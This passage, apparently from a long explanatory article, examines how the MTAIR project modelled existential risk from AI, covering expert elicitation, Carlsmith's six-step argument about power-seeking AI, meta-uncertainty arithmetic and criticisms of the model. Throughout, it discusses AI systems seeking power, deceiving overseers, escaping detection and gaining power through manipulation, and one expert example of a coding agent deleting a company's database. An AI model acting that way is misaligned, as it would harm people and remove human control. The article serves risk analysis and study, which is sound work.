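Averaging node by node can distort the result even in such a field. For example, a catastrophe might require an AI to be misaligned and then to escape detection. One expert gives these steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, because she expects misalignment to be common but easy to spot. Another gives 0.1 and 0.9, because he expects it to be rare but subtle. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 9%. Averaging their numbers gives 0.5 at each step and a 25% chance of catastrophe, which neither expert believes. A modeller can avoid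 this by running the model separately with each expert's numbers and averaging the results, but then every expert has to answer every question.

The team also had a more basic reason for holding back. Many elicitation projects ask about concrete events in the near future, or about preferences between outcomes that everyone understands. Most questions about advanced AI are of neither kind. Asking when HLMI will arrive isn't much use if respondents mean different things by HLMI, or if some of them think the concept makes no sense. Experts also disagree about what belongs in the graph. The team therefore wanted to understand how experts thought about the subject and what they disagreed on before asking for any numbers, and it didn't try to extract a correct answer from their debates.

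*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments about AI risk into separate claims and labels each as causal, factual or a forecast. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses existential risk from AI, make very different forecasts. The analysis traces this difference to two earlier disagreements, about whether the arguments for risk have any testable content and whether the story of an AI escaping is coherent. Averaging their probabilities of catastrophe would hide their disagreement about what counts as evidence.

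### Sorting cards

Manheim worked on new elicitation methods with Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble. The method they described in most detail is a version of pile sorting, which sociologists and anthropologists use to learn how people organise a subject. An expert gets a board of movable cards, each with a term related to AI or AI safety. Under the sample prompt, the expert groups the cards in a way that seems useful for understanding the terms, and explains the reasons and any doubts while doing so. If a term is missing, the expert can add a card for it.

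The interviewer asks what a term means to the expert, why certain cards are together and how they relate. The interviewer also asks whether other people would agree, which can show whether the expert knows that a view is disputed. Many terms fit into more than one group, so the team encouraged people to duplicate cards. For example, someone might put "deception" with problems that arise in training and again with ways an AI could gain power.

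After each session, the team had the final arrangement of the cards and its own notes on the main questions and uncertainties. It planned to compare these across experts and look for conflicting ways of thinking about AI safety.

The team found no clear way to present the results except in a long qualitative discussion. Researchers often analyse pile sorts by counting how many people put each pair of cards together. If 18 out of 20 people group two terms together, the terms count as close. These counts are easy to interpret when everyone sorts the same cards and puts each card in one pile. But MTAIR's participants could copy cards and write new ones, and much of what the team wanted to know came from the conversation.

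Piles of cards also don't show how terms should be connected in a graph. Two experts might both put "computing power" next to "HLMI", although one thinks computing power will bring about HLMI and the other thinks it is only a convenient way to estimate when HLMI will arrive. The piles alone would not reveal this difference, though the interviewer's questions could. Card sorting therefore looks better suited to finding disputed terms than to deciding where the graph's arrows go.

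After trying the method on its own members, the team planned to run the sessions with outside experts if the feedback was positive. It was also writing a paper on where past elicitation projects had succeeded or failed. Neither the paper nor any results from outside sessions seem to have been published. Englander's later forum posts include no such results, and the 2023 model used existing estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report. According to ALTER (2026), Manheim's organisation was focused mainly on AI policy and standards by mid-2026.

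### What a number means at each kind of node

Even when experts agree on the terms, a request for "a probability" can mean several things. The team did not sort its questions by kind, but the nodes require at least four sorts of number:

| What the modeller wants to know | Example | What the expert supplies | What could show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something will happen by a date | HLMI by year X | A forecast | The date arrives |
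| Whether a lasting claim about nature is true | Human neocortex is uniform | A credence | Further research, perhaps |
| How much a claim matters for another question | What a uniform neocortex implies about machines | A likelihood ratio | Very little before HLMI exists |
| How far to trust a method | Extrapolation from AI trends | A weight | The method's record elsewhere |

Forecasts are the easiest to check. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, where 0 is perfect. Scores over many questions show whose forecasts to trust. But HLMI will arrive at most once, so modellers would have to judge forecasters by their record on other questions.

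The credence for a lasting fact is easy to misread. If a neuroscientist gives 70% to "human neocortex is uniform", this should mean she is 70% sure of the claim. But uniformity comes in degrees, and she might instead mean that the cortex is mostly uniform. The software would then treat the neocortex as not uniform in 30% of its runs, even though she has no doubt about how uniform it is.

To measure a claim's relevance, the modeller has to ask experts for two probabilities, not just their ratio. A claim with a probability of 0.6 if improvement is easy and 0.3 if it is hard has the same ratio, 2, as a claim with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45. But if the claims turn out to be false, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 for the first and 0.1 / 0.55 = 0.18 for the second, so the second claim's being false would be much stronger evidence against easy improvement. The modeller could not calculate this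 from the original ratio alone.

Weights have a different limitation, which is that experts can use them to rate methods only relative to each other. Someone who thinks that all three of MTAIR's methods for estimating when HLMI will arrive are hopeless still has to give them weights that add up to 1.

Sometimes the best answer to a question is conditional. For example, an expert asked how fast hardware will improve may say it depends on whether AI speeds up economic growth before HLMI, and give a separate distribution for each case. The team noted that it could use such an answer to change the graph as well as the numbers.

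### "Will mesa-optimizers emerge?"

The team gave this as an example of a question it could not simply put to experts. Researchers disagree about what a mesa-optimizer is, so their answers would be about different claims. One might count any trained system that searches through possible actions and answer 95%, while another might count only HLMI with a dangerous objective of its own and answer 20%. The average, 57.5%, would not be an estimate for either claim. Asking more people would make the average more stable but would not make its meaning clearer.

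The wording would also affect who answers. People who aren't already worried about mesa-optimizers are less likely to know the term, and so less likely to give a useful answer. Suppose that 20 of 100 machine learning researchers know the term and would answer 70% on average, while the other 80 would answer 20% on average if somebody explained it. If only those who knew the term answered the survey, the average would be 70%, compared with 30% for the whole group.

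A modeller could instead ask a narrower question, such as whether a network trained on a given task will contain an algorithm that compares possible plans. But this question can replace the original node only if the rest of the map depends on the same information. A later part of MTAIR's map covers whether the algorithm's objective is unsafe, so the definition must cover objectives too.

### Who counts as an expert?

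The team's choice of experts depended on the question. For disputes about definitions, it thought the relevant people were mostly in AI safety and closely related fields. For other nodes, it might need machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists. It also wanted to put many questions to several groups, since people from different fields might have different ideas of how one outcome affects another.

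The researchers the team most wanted to reach had the least time. The team thought that leaders of a field see it very differently from people doing routine research, and hoped that its methods could give suitable weight to the leaders' views of the model's structure. This weighting would depend heavily on whom the team chose as leaders, and people in AI safety disagree about who the leaders are.

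Knowing a subject well also doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting it. The team saw good reasons to think that generalist forecasters have an advantage at prediction, and considered combining them with specialists. The specialists would propose mental models, and the forecasters would put numbers on them. This approach works best for events tied to a date, because forecasters improve by finding out whether they were right, and they may never find out about a lasting fact or the strength of an argument.

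Experts and forecasters can disagree enormously. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent prediction records, while the concerned group consisted of domain experts. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The cruxes the participants identified explained little of the gap. The organisers chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence about experts and forecasters in general. But the result does suggest that long discussion and a list of cruxes may leave most of a disagreement unexplained.

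### Representing how sure an expert is

Two experts can both answer 30% even if one has studied the question for years and the other is guessing. The team considered several ways to record this difference.

The team expected to use distributions over probabilities, also called second-order probabilities. For example, the guessing expert might say that the right probability is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. For a single event, this is the same as saying 30%, the average. The distribution matters when the same doubt affects two nodes. If a catastrophe needs two independent steps, each with a firm probability of 30%, its probability is 30% × 30% = 9%. If there is an equal chance that both steps have a probability of 10% or that both have a probability of 50%, the catastrophe's probability is (1% + 25%) / 2 = 13%.

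Imprecise probabilities avoid false precision, but their ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. If ten steps in a row each have a probability between 50% and 90%, the chance that all ten happen is between 0.1% and 35%.

Dempster–Shafer theory separates evidence for a claim, evidence against it and ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. Its "plausibility" is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could have stars too. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance. An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe might have strong evidence on both sides and no ignorance, or might be 99.6% ignorant, with a belief of 0.1% in catastrophe and 0.3% in no catastrophe. Lohn argues that policymakers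 should treat these as different claims, and so should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against.

The theory also has a rule for combining sources, but it can give strange results when they strongly disagree, as is common in the debate over AI risk. Suppose one expert gives 99% to a fast takeoff and 1% to a moderate one, while another gives 99% to a slow takeoff and 1% to a moderate one. The rule discards every combination in which the experts contradict each other. This leaves only "moderate", which gets 100% although both experts thought it very unlikely.

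Subjective logic uses the same three quantities and adds a base rate, which is the probability someone would give without any evidence. If the base rate for a star on each of the die's unseen sides is 1/2, the probability of a star is 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2 ≈ 42%. A simulation can use this ordinary probability, but the less the expert knows, the more it depends on the base rate.

### Doubts about the whole exercise

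The team listed the reliability of expert elicitation, both in general and in its own project, among its meta-uncertainties. The list also included cognitive biases, unknown unknowns, and doubts about long-term forecasting and the model itself.

A user who distrusts the model could end up expecting a higher risk than the model gives. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and the user gives that estimate half the weight. The user then needs a second estimate for the other half. If the second estimate is 1%, the combined estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 10.5%, but if it is 50%, the combined estimate is 35%. Users may then disagree mostly about the second estimate, which comes from outside the model.

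### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts directly for risk levels in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whereas MTAIR wanted to settle the concepts first. MIT FutureTech, a research group, led the study with researchers from the University of Queensland, and Manheim is one of its many co-authors. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included professors, policymakers, risk managers at large companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

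The study covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated only those they said they knew about, so the number of ratings ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Each point stood for a 1% probability. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a less measurable harm such as a global collapse of democracy.

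Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophe:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
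| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The order of the risks is less certain than it appears in the table. For example, the 95% intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap. Saeri and colleagues also warned that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

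### Asking directly or agreeing on a structure first

The direct approach produced numbers from hundreds of people within three months, while MTAIR's approach seems to have produced none from outside the team. The direct approach didn't require experts to accept anyone's graph, so people with very different theories could answer the same questionnaire. The questionnaire also covered environmental damage, fraud and other risks that the MTAIR map leaves out.

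Experts still disagreed about what some terms meant. One risk was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". In explaining how severe they thought this risk was, one expert commented that current AI tools could not yet create their own goals. Another counted as an example a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while working through its own list of subtasks. The later rounds let experts read such comments and reconsider, but the final average still combined different interpretations. Experts also disagreed about whether the risk about AI welfare meant harm to machines or to people, and Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts.

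The study can't give the probability of at least one catastrophe because it did not collect estimates of how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. A Bayesian network with the same risks would require more estimates from the experts, but it would give this probability.

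Several of the risks cause others. One expert described competitive dynamics as a cause of many of the other risks. Another gave lack of transparency a low severity because the harms it leads to were already elsewhere on the list. Someone who included those harms would have rated it higher, even while agreeing about every event and its causes. A graph would remove this difference by making lack of transparency a separate node with arrows to its consequences.

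A graph would also show what to revise when something changes. If a new tool made deceptive systems much easier to detect, a user of MTAIR's map could change the chance of detection and recalculate the risk. The Delphi team would have to ask its experts again, since it doesn't know how much each estimate depends on detection.

Some approaches fall in between. The risk modeller Jakub Krys prefers narrow questions because, in his experience, they elicit better judgments, though he accepts that modellers must then reliably derive the final result from the answers. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build small, simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions. The experts supply the structure, but every node is something people can forecast. This makes the numbers easier to interpret, but such a tree can include a claim like the uniformity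 of the neocortex only if someone turns it into a forecast, for example of what a particular study will find.

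## What happened when the project put numbers into a model?

Martin, Chrisman and Englander started their 2023 model from Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI instead of the 2021 map. They chose it because it was complete and gave a probability for every step, so they could use existing judgments rather than collect new ones from experts. Their model has three parts: the chain of events from Carlsmith's report, some broader arguments about whether to believe such chains, and the logic that combines the two.

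Chrisman's job at Lumina gives him a stake in Analytica, which *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* promotes along with the model. The article's main success story is a dispute over old oil platforms off the California coast, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after a model refocused the discussion. Lumina's Max Henrion led that analysis. Chrisman's stake matters less for the AI model's main arithmetic, which anyone can check by hand, than for the claim that models help opposing camps agree. The parties to the oil dispute could also probably measure more of what they were arguing about than people who disagree about AI risk can.

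### Six propositions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) wrote about machines he called APS systems. They have advanced abilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They are strategically aware, meaning that they understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people.

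He gave each proposition a credence on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

| Proposition, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's credence in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
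| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Here, "aligned" means only that a system wouldn't seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters. It may still have other flaws.

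Carlsmith's reasons are more informative than the numbers. He gave the second proposition 80% rather than more because collections of specialised systems might do most of the tasks that seem to need an agent. He gave the third only 40% because he found it hard to judge how often a dangerous system would still look safe enough to use, especially with developers watching for deception. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than humans losing control.

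Most of these propositions describe events or conditions in the world, but the sixth and last is a claim about value, although it looks like another event. Someone could agree about everything that happens in the takeover and still answer "no", for example because they expect the machines to create a good future.

Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. He got about 1% when he entered low values for all the propositions and about 40% when he entered high ones. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%, without giving new credences for the separate propositions in his note.

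Users of the 2023 model enter their own six probabilities with sliders and see the product after each stage. They also choose a time frame, but they don't enter it because the calculation doesn't include a date. If one person enters probabilities for 2050 and another for 2100, their results aren't comparable, even though they appear to be.

### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, had asked other researchers to review his report and give their own credences. The model includes these estimates, which Martin, Chrisman and Englander dated to August 2022. With all the reviewers selected, the median of their results was 9.15%.

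The reviewers' overall estimates differed by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes an estimate of 0.00002% from the philosopher David Thorstad. Ben Garfinkel's credences implied 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent.

The model shows "null" instead of a probability for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. The median of 9.15% excludes these blanks, so the reviewers who objected most strongly to the structure have no influence on it.

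*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also contains two distributions fitted to the reviewers' answers. One uses the median and spread of all reviewers' answers for each proposition. It implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%. The other uses a group described only as the "selected experts". In that distribution, half of experts would put the risk below 1%, and 10% would put it above 15%.

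The choice of reviewers may explain some of the gap between the medians of 1% and 9.15%, but the difference in method would produce a gap even with the same reviewers. The 9.15% comes from multiplying each reviewer's own six answers and taking the median of the results. The fitted distributions treat the six questions separately, so they mix one reviewer's pessimistic answers with another's optimistic ones. For example, if two of three imaginary reviewers give 0.9 to both steps of a two-step argument and the third gives 0.1 to both, their own results are 81%, 81% and 1%, with a median of 81%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer from a randomly chosen reviewer, it gets 81% in four cases out of nine, 9% in four and 1% in one. The median is then 9%, even though the reviewers' answers are the same.

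Newer estimates appeared in October 2023, two months after the model. The forecasting company Good Judgment had put Carlsmith's questions to 21 superforecasters, and its final medians dated from May of that year:

| Proposition | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
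| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three propositions higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. Comparing only the totals would have hidden this difference. They apparently expected dangerous machines to be feasible, tempting to build and hard to align, but also expected people to contain them.

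Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, less than the 1% they gave for all six together. Some of that difference comes from the same effect as in the example with three reviewers. The superforecasters' total and Carlsmith's also depend on the sixth proposition, to which they gave 40% and he gave 95%. That gap may reflect different values as much as different forecasts. Carlsmith thought so, and gave this as one reason for not moving far towards the superforecasters' answer. He also found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive and doubted how far their skill extends to questions about the distant future.

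### Why more uncertainty lowers the median

Someone who enters 40% for a proposition may feel that 20% or 60% would be just as reasonable. The 2023 model represents this doubt, a form of what the project calls meta-uncertainty, by replacing each probability with a distribution over probabilities.

It uses a logit-normal distribution. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds:

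logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of about 2.2, and 10% has a logit of about −2.2. Logits can take any value, so a modeller can draw them from a bell curve and convert them back to probabilities without getting one below 0 or above 1. For each proposition, the model centres the curve on a chosen estimate, such as Carlsmith's or the reviewers' median, and gives the curve the same variance as the reviewers' logits.

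Users can also apply the same variance to all six inputs. With Carlsmith's inputs and no meta-uncertainty, the result is 5%. As the variance increases, the median falls to about 0.75%, so being less sure of every step seems to lower the estimated risk.

Two steps are enough to show why. Suppose each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance, and that the two are independent:

| First step | Second step | Chance of this pair | Probability that both happen |
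|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 25% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.01 |

The median of the last column is 0.09, and the mean is (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.25. Giving both steps a firm probability of 0.5 would make the median and the mean 0.25, so adding uncertainty lowers the median but leaves the mean unchanged. One low probability makes the product small, and a high probability at the other step can't make up for it because no probability is above 1. A few very high products balance the many low ones in the mean but don't affect the median.

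The mean is the right measure of how likely a catastrophe is. If the world faced 100 independent situations like the one in the table, both steps would happen in about 25 of them, not 9. Martin, Chrisman and Englander reached the same conclusion and called the apparent fall in risk an illusion. They were responding to the forum writer Froolow, who had added meta-uncertainty to Carlsmith's argument and concluded that the risk was lower than people thought. Froolow's headline figure, from a survey of 42 forum readers, was 1.6%. This was the geometric mean of the odds, which very low values pull down sharply. The ordinary mean of the same results was 9.65%.

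The same mathematics does support a surprising conclusion about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that people have found no sign of other civilisations although there seem to be so many places for them. If there is a 1% chance that the galaxy contains a million other civilisations and a 99% chance that it contains none, the average is 10,000, but the most likely outcome is still that there are none. The shape of the distribution matters here because the puzzle depends on how likely the number is to be zero. In Carlsmith's case the uncertain quantity is itself a probability, and for a single event only its mean matters.

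The mean in the 2023 model falls very slightly as the variance rises, because the model holds the median of each input fixed. An input of 95% has much more room to fall than to rise, so spreading it out lowers its mean. Spreading out an input of 40% raises its mean, because it has more room to rise. Four of Carlsmith's six inputs are above 50%, and the net effect is a small drop.

A more serious weakness is that the model treats the six uncertainties as independent. The mean of a product depends on how its factors move together:

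E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

In the example with two steps, suppose that the probabilities are equally likely to be both 0.9 or both 0.1. The covariance is then 0.16, and the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.41. Real estimates seem likely to be correlated in a similar way, because a person who underestimates how hard it is to align a machine may well underestimate how hard it is to stop one, since both depend on how well people understand it. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* acknowledges that the covariances are probably not zero, but the model has no way to enter them. The model may therefore understate the risk, for a reason unrelated to the median.

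### When survival needs every step

Carlsmith worried that a chain of six propositions might bias people's answers. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. They may also avoid very high probabilities out of caution, in which case every added step lowers the result. One commenter on the reviews gave the example of adding ten conditions that nobody seriously doubts. Assigning each one 99% would reduce an estimate by about a tenth. Garfinkel thought the number of steps might have biased his own estimate of 0.4% downwards. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, was more pessimistic than his six answers implied, partly for this reason.

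As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument in three steps, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to the original. But he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement proves little. He also wrote the argument in positive form, as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. This changed only the wording, because in both forms a single false proposition is enough to avoid catastrophe.

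Some people think the structure itself is backwards. Nate Soares, who also reviewed the report, has listed many things that he believes must *all* go right for humanity to survive. On this view, survival is conjunctive and catastrophe is disjunctive, because any one failure can cause it.

Meta-uncertainty then pushes the median in the opposite direction. Suppose survival needs two successes, each with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, as before. The chance of survival has a mean of 25% and a median of 9%, so the chance of catastrophe has a mean of 75% and a median of 91%. With firm probabilities of 0.5, the chance of catastrophe would also be 75%. Being less sure of each step raises the median but not the mean, so the increase in danger is no more real than the earlier fall.

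The choice between the two structures matters. Soares's case rests on the number of groups building powerful AI. If any of them could cause the catastrophe, somebody has to build an aligned system and quickly use it to remove the danger from all the others. Critics reply that humanity has never survived a threat by meeting a complete list of conditions, and that people often cope in ways nobody planned. The two sides disagree about structure because they disagree about how the world responds to danger.

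Martin, Chrisman and Englander thought users should be uncertain about the model's structure, but they built only Carlsmith's version. A fuller model could give each structure a probability, as the 2021 map did with its rival projections of algorithmic progress. If someone gave 70% to a structure that implies a 5% risk and 30% to one that implies 60%, the total risk would be 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%. By comparison, raising any one of Carlsmith's inputs to 100% would increase his 5% to about 13% at most.

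### How arguments return to the calculation

The six propositions leave out most of the analogies and general arguments in the 2021 map. Similar arguments return in the 2023 model as an outside view, this time applied to the prediction of catastrophe itself.

The article discusses five comparisons. One treats advanced AI as a second intelligent species, which might displace humans as humans have displaced other animals. The other four are about predictions of existential catastrophes, the most important century in history, the distant future in general, and technologies that were supposed to transform society.

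Most of the discussion of predictions favours scepticism. For example, people who warn of a disaster often describe what will happen "without countermeasures", and listeners may mistake this for a forecast that nobody will take any. Martin, Chrisman and Englander call this mistake "sleepwalk bias" and cite the Cold War, when even bitter rivals avoided nuclear war. The near-zero rate of permanent, dramatic change in earlier centuries also suggests that such change is unlikely in this one, but Holden Karnofsky has replied that the present is already unusual, because economic growth at current rates would reach physical limits within a few thousand years.

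None of this reasoning enters the calculation directly, because the model records it only in hatched nodes with dashed arrows. Users are supposed to consider it and then enter credences for two outside-view inputs, on a scale from 0 (the considerations imply no risk) to 1 (they imply certain catastrophe). The 2021 map would have included questions about whether each claim is true and how much it matters. In this model, users make both judgments in their heads, so nobody else can find out which comparison led to the answer.

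The model then combines the credences by weight. The outside view always has a weight of 1, and the user decides how much the chain of events should count in comparison. If the chain gives 5%, the outside view gives 20%, and the chain has a weight of 3, the average is:

(3 × 5% + 1 × 20%) / 4 = 8.75%

With equal weights, it would be 12.5%. Other weights set how much each reviewer counts within the chain and how much each of the two outside-view inputs counts on its own side.

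### Is the average a probability of anything?

The average of two probabilities for the same event is a coherent probability for that event, so a person can adopt 8.75% as a credence and bet on it without contradicting themselves. This holds only if the inputs meet some conditions that the model doesn't enforce.

The inputs have to be about the same event. Carlsmith's chain covers catastrophes from misaligned, power-seeking systems by 2070. The comparison with a second species has no date, and a user may well read it as covering every way that machines could displace people. If so, averaging the two would combine the probabilities of different events over different periods.

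*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* is also unclear about what the outside-view credence measures. It compares the credence to likelihood in statistics, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, but elsewhere describes it as a rating of how far the arguments by themselves support the conclusion. These measures behave differently. An argument that favours catastrophe by a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise an estimate of 5% to about 9.5%. But if a user rates the argument's support at 0.03, the model averages this with 5% and the estimate falls, even though the user thinks the argument slightly favours catastrophe.

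A poor record of past predictions is harder still to put on the scale, since distrust of the chain doesn't supply a second estimate.

Another danger is counting the same doubt twice. Carlsmith wrote that his picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both points in his credences, so a user who averages them with a sceptical outside view discounts them a second time.

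Finally, the weights should change as evidence comes in. Suppose they are the user's probabilities that each view is correct, so that 3 to 1 means 75% and 25%. Suppose also that a power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, which had a 13.5% chance under Carlsmith's chain and, say, a 2% chance under the outside view. By Bayes' rule, the new odds between the views are 3 × 13.5 to 1 × 2, or about 20 to 1. In the model, the weights stay at 3 to 1 until somebody moves the slider. If the weights aren't probabilities, there is no rule for changing them.

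The average is probably best understood as one person's credence after thinking about several arguments, with a rough record of how they reached it. That may be enough for a private decision, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on governments' use of such numbers, applies a stricter standard. It accepts forecasting as an academic exercise and as a help to companies, but argues that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A weight chosen with a slider is clearly open to this objection, because no one can show that someone who prefers 1 to 3 is mistaken.

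### Criticism from a workshop

After publishing the model, one of its makers discussed it with fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme, and posted their criticisms under the article. Most of the criticisms were about the propositions rather than the numbers.

The fellows found that the third proposition merges very different situations. It can be true that alignment is hard and that some developers have managed it anyway, while reckless competitors have not. Anyone who goes on to estimate the chance of large-scale damage therefore has to consider several worlds at once. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

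| Situation, given that alignment is hard | Probability | Chance of over $1 trillion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems help with defence | 30% | 40% |
| Early accidents lead to a strong response | 30% | 50% |
| A misaligned system advances too fast for any response | 10% | 95% |
| Progress is slow, but every system is misaligned | 30% | 90% |

The total is 12% + 15% + 9.5% + 27% = 63.5%, close to Carlsmith's 65%. But a user who enters 65% on a slider has to do this whole calculation by intuition. The next step is harder, because the damage itself is evidence about which situation the world is in. Given the damage, the probability that every system is misaligned rises from 30% to 27 / 63.5 = 43%, and the probability that aligned systems are helping falls from 30% to 19%. A user who doesn't account for these changes will underestimate the chance that humanity loses control. The 2021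 map had a similar gap, since it also couldn't represent a world with both aligned and misaligned machines.

The trillion-dollar threshold fits some scenarios badly. A system might gain power through entirely legal means, as people hand it more and more responsibility, or through quiet manipulation and economic pressure. Neither route has to cause visible damage before the takeover is complete. If a takeover happens without a trillion dollars of damage, the fourth proposition is false, and the product of the six inputs leaves that takeover out. Carlsmith knew that catastrophes could happen without all six propositions being true and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases, but the model doesn't include this adjustment. The fellows also asked whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion dollars.

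The numerical model also leaves out structural risks, because Carlsmith limited his report to power-seeking. Rapid technological or social change could end in catastrophe without any machine seeking power. The 2021 map had at least one such end state, "Extreme Moloch", so the numerical model covers fewer dangers than the map it was supposed to build on.

Differing definitions were also a problem. Forecasters usually predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they often define through tests of human-like ability on many tasks. A machine could pass such tests without being able to plan long-term, so a forecast for AGI is a poor substitute for one about APS systems. Consistent with this concern, the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance for AGI.

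The fellows thought Carlsmith's structure leans towards optimism, but didn't want to replace it with one that leans towards pessimism. They also recommended giving the outside view as much weight as the chain, more than it had by default. One of their reasons was that investors did not seem to expect transformative AI soon. Investors have since put a great deal of money into AI, though they can expect large profits from a technology without expecting it to transform the world.

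### Tyler Cowen's demand for a model

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen complaining on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023 that people had seriously discussed AI and existential risk for about 20 years without producing "a single model". He invited them to publish their models so that others could examine the assumptions. When the MTAIR article appeared three months later, a reader pointed to a prediction market on whether Cowen would accept by October that somebody had built an "actual mathematical model", and suggested that MTAIR's might qualify.

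One of the model's makers argued that it plausibly did. The model goes through the process in causal steps, each conditional on the one before, and users can take some of the inputs from more detailed technical models. For political questions, he thought a mathematical model would be the wrong tool anyway. People estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan by running war games and asking experts, not by solving equations. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but they can't use that model to predict whether a government will decide to build a bomb.

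Another commenter doubted that Cowen would be satisfied, writing that to an economist, "models and survey results are different things". The commenter said an economist would want to specify the incentives of the AI companies, the machines, and perhaps regulators and thieves, and then work out how they would behave.

The second commenter seems to have understood the request better. The 2023 model makes its assumptions explicit, which is part of what Cowen asked for, and a disagreement about the fifth proposition is easier to discuss than a disagreement about doom. But somebody has to supply a number for each step, and the model doesn't include the reasons for that number. Carlsmith's report does discuss incentives at length. He expected less cautious developers to deploy risky systems first and the rest to follow to avoid falling behind, which was one of his reasons for giving the fourth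 proposition 65%. The calculation uses only the 65%, so a user who thinks competition between developers has become fiercer has to guess how far to move the slider.

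## Can the model tell a decision-maker what an action would change?

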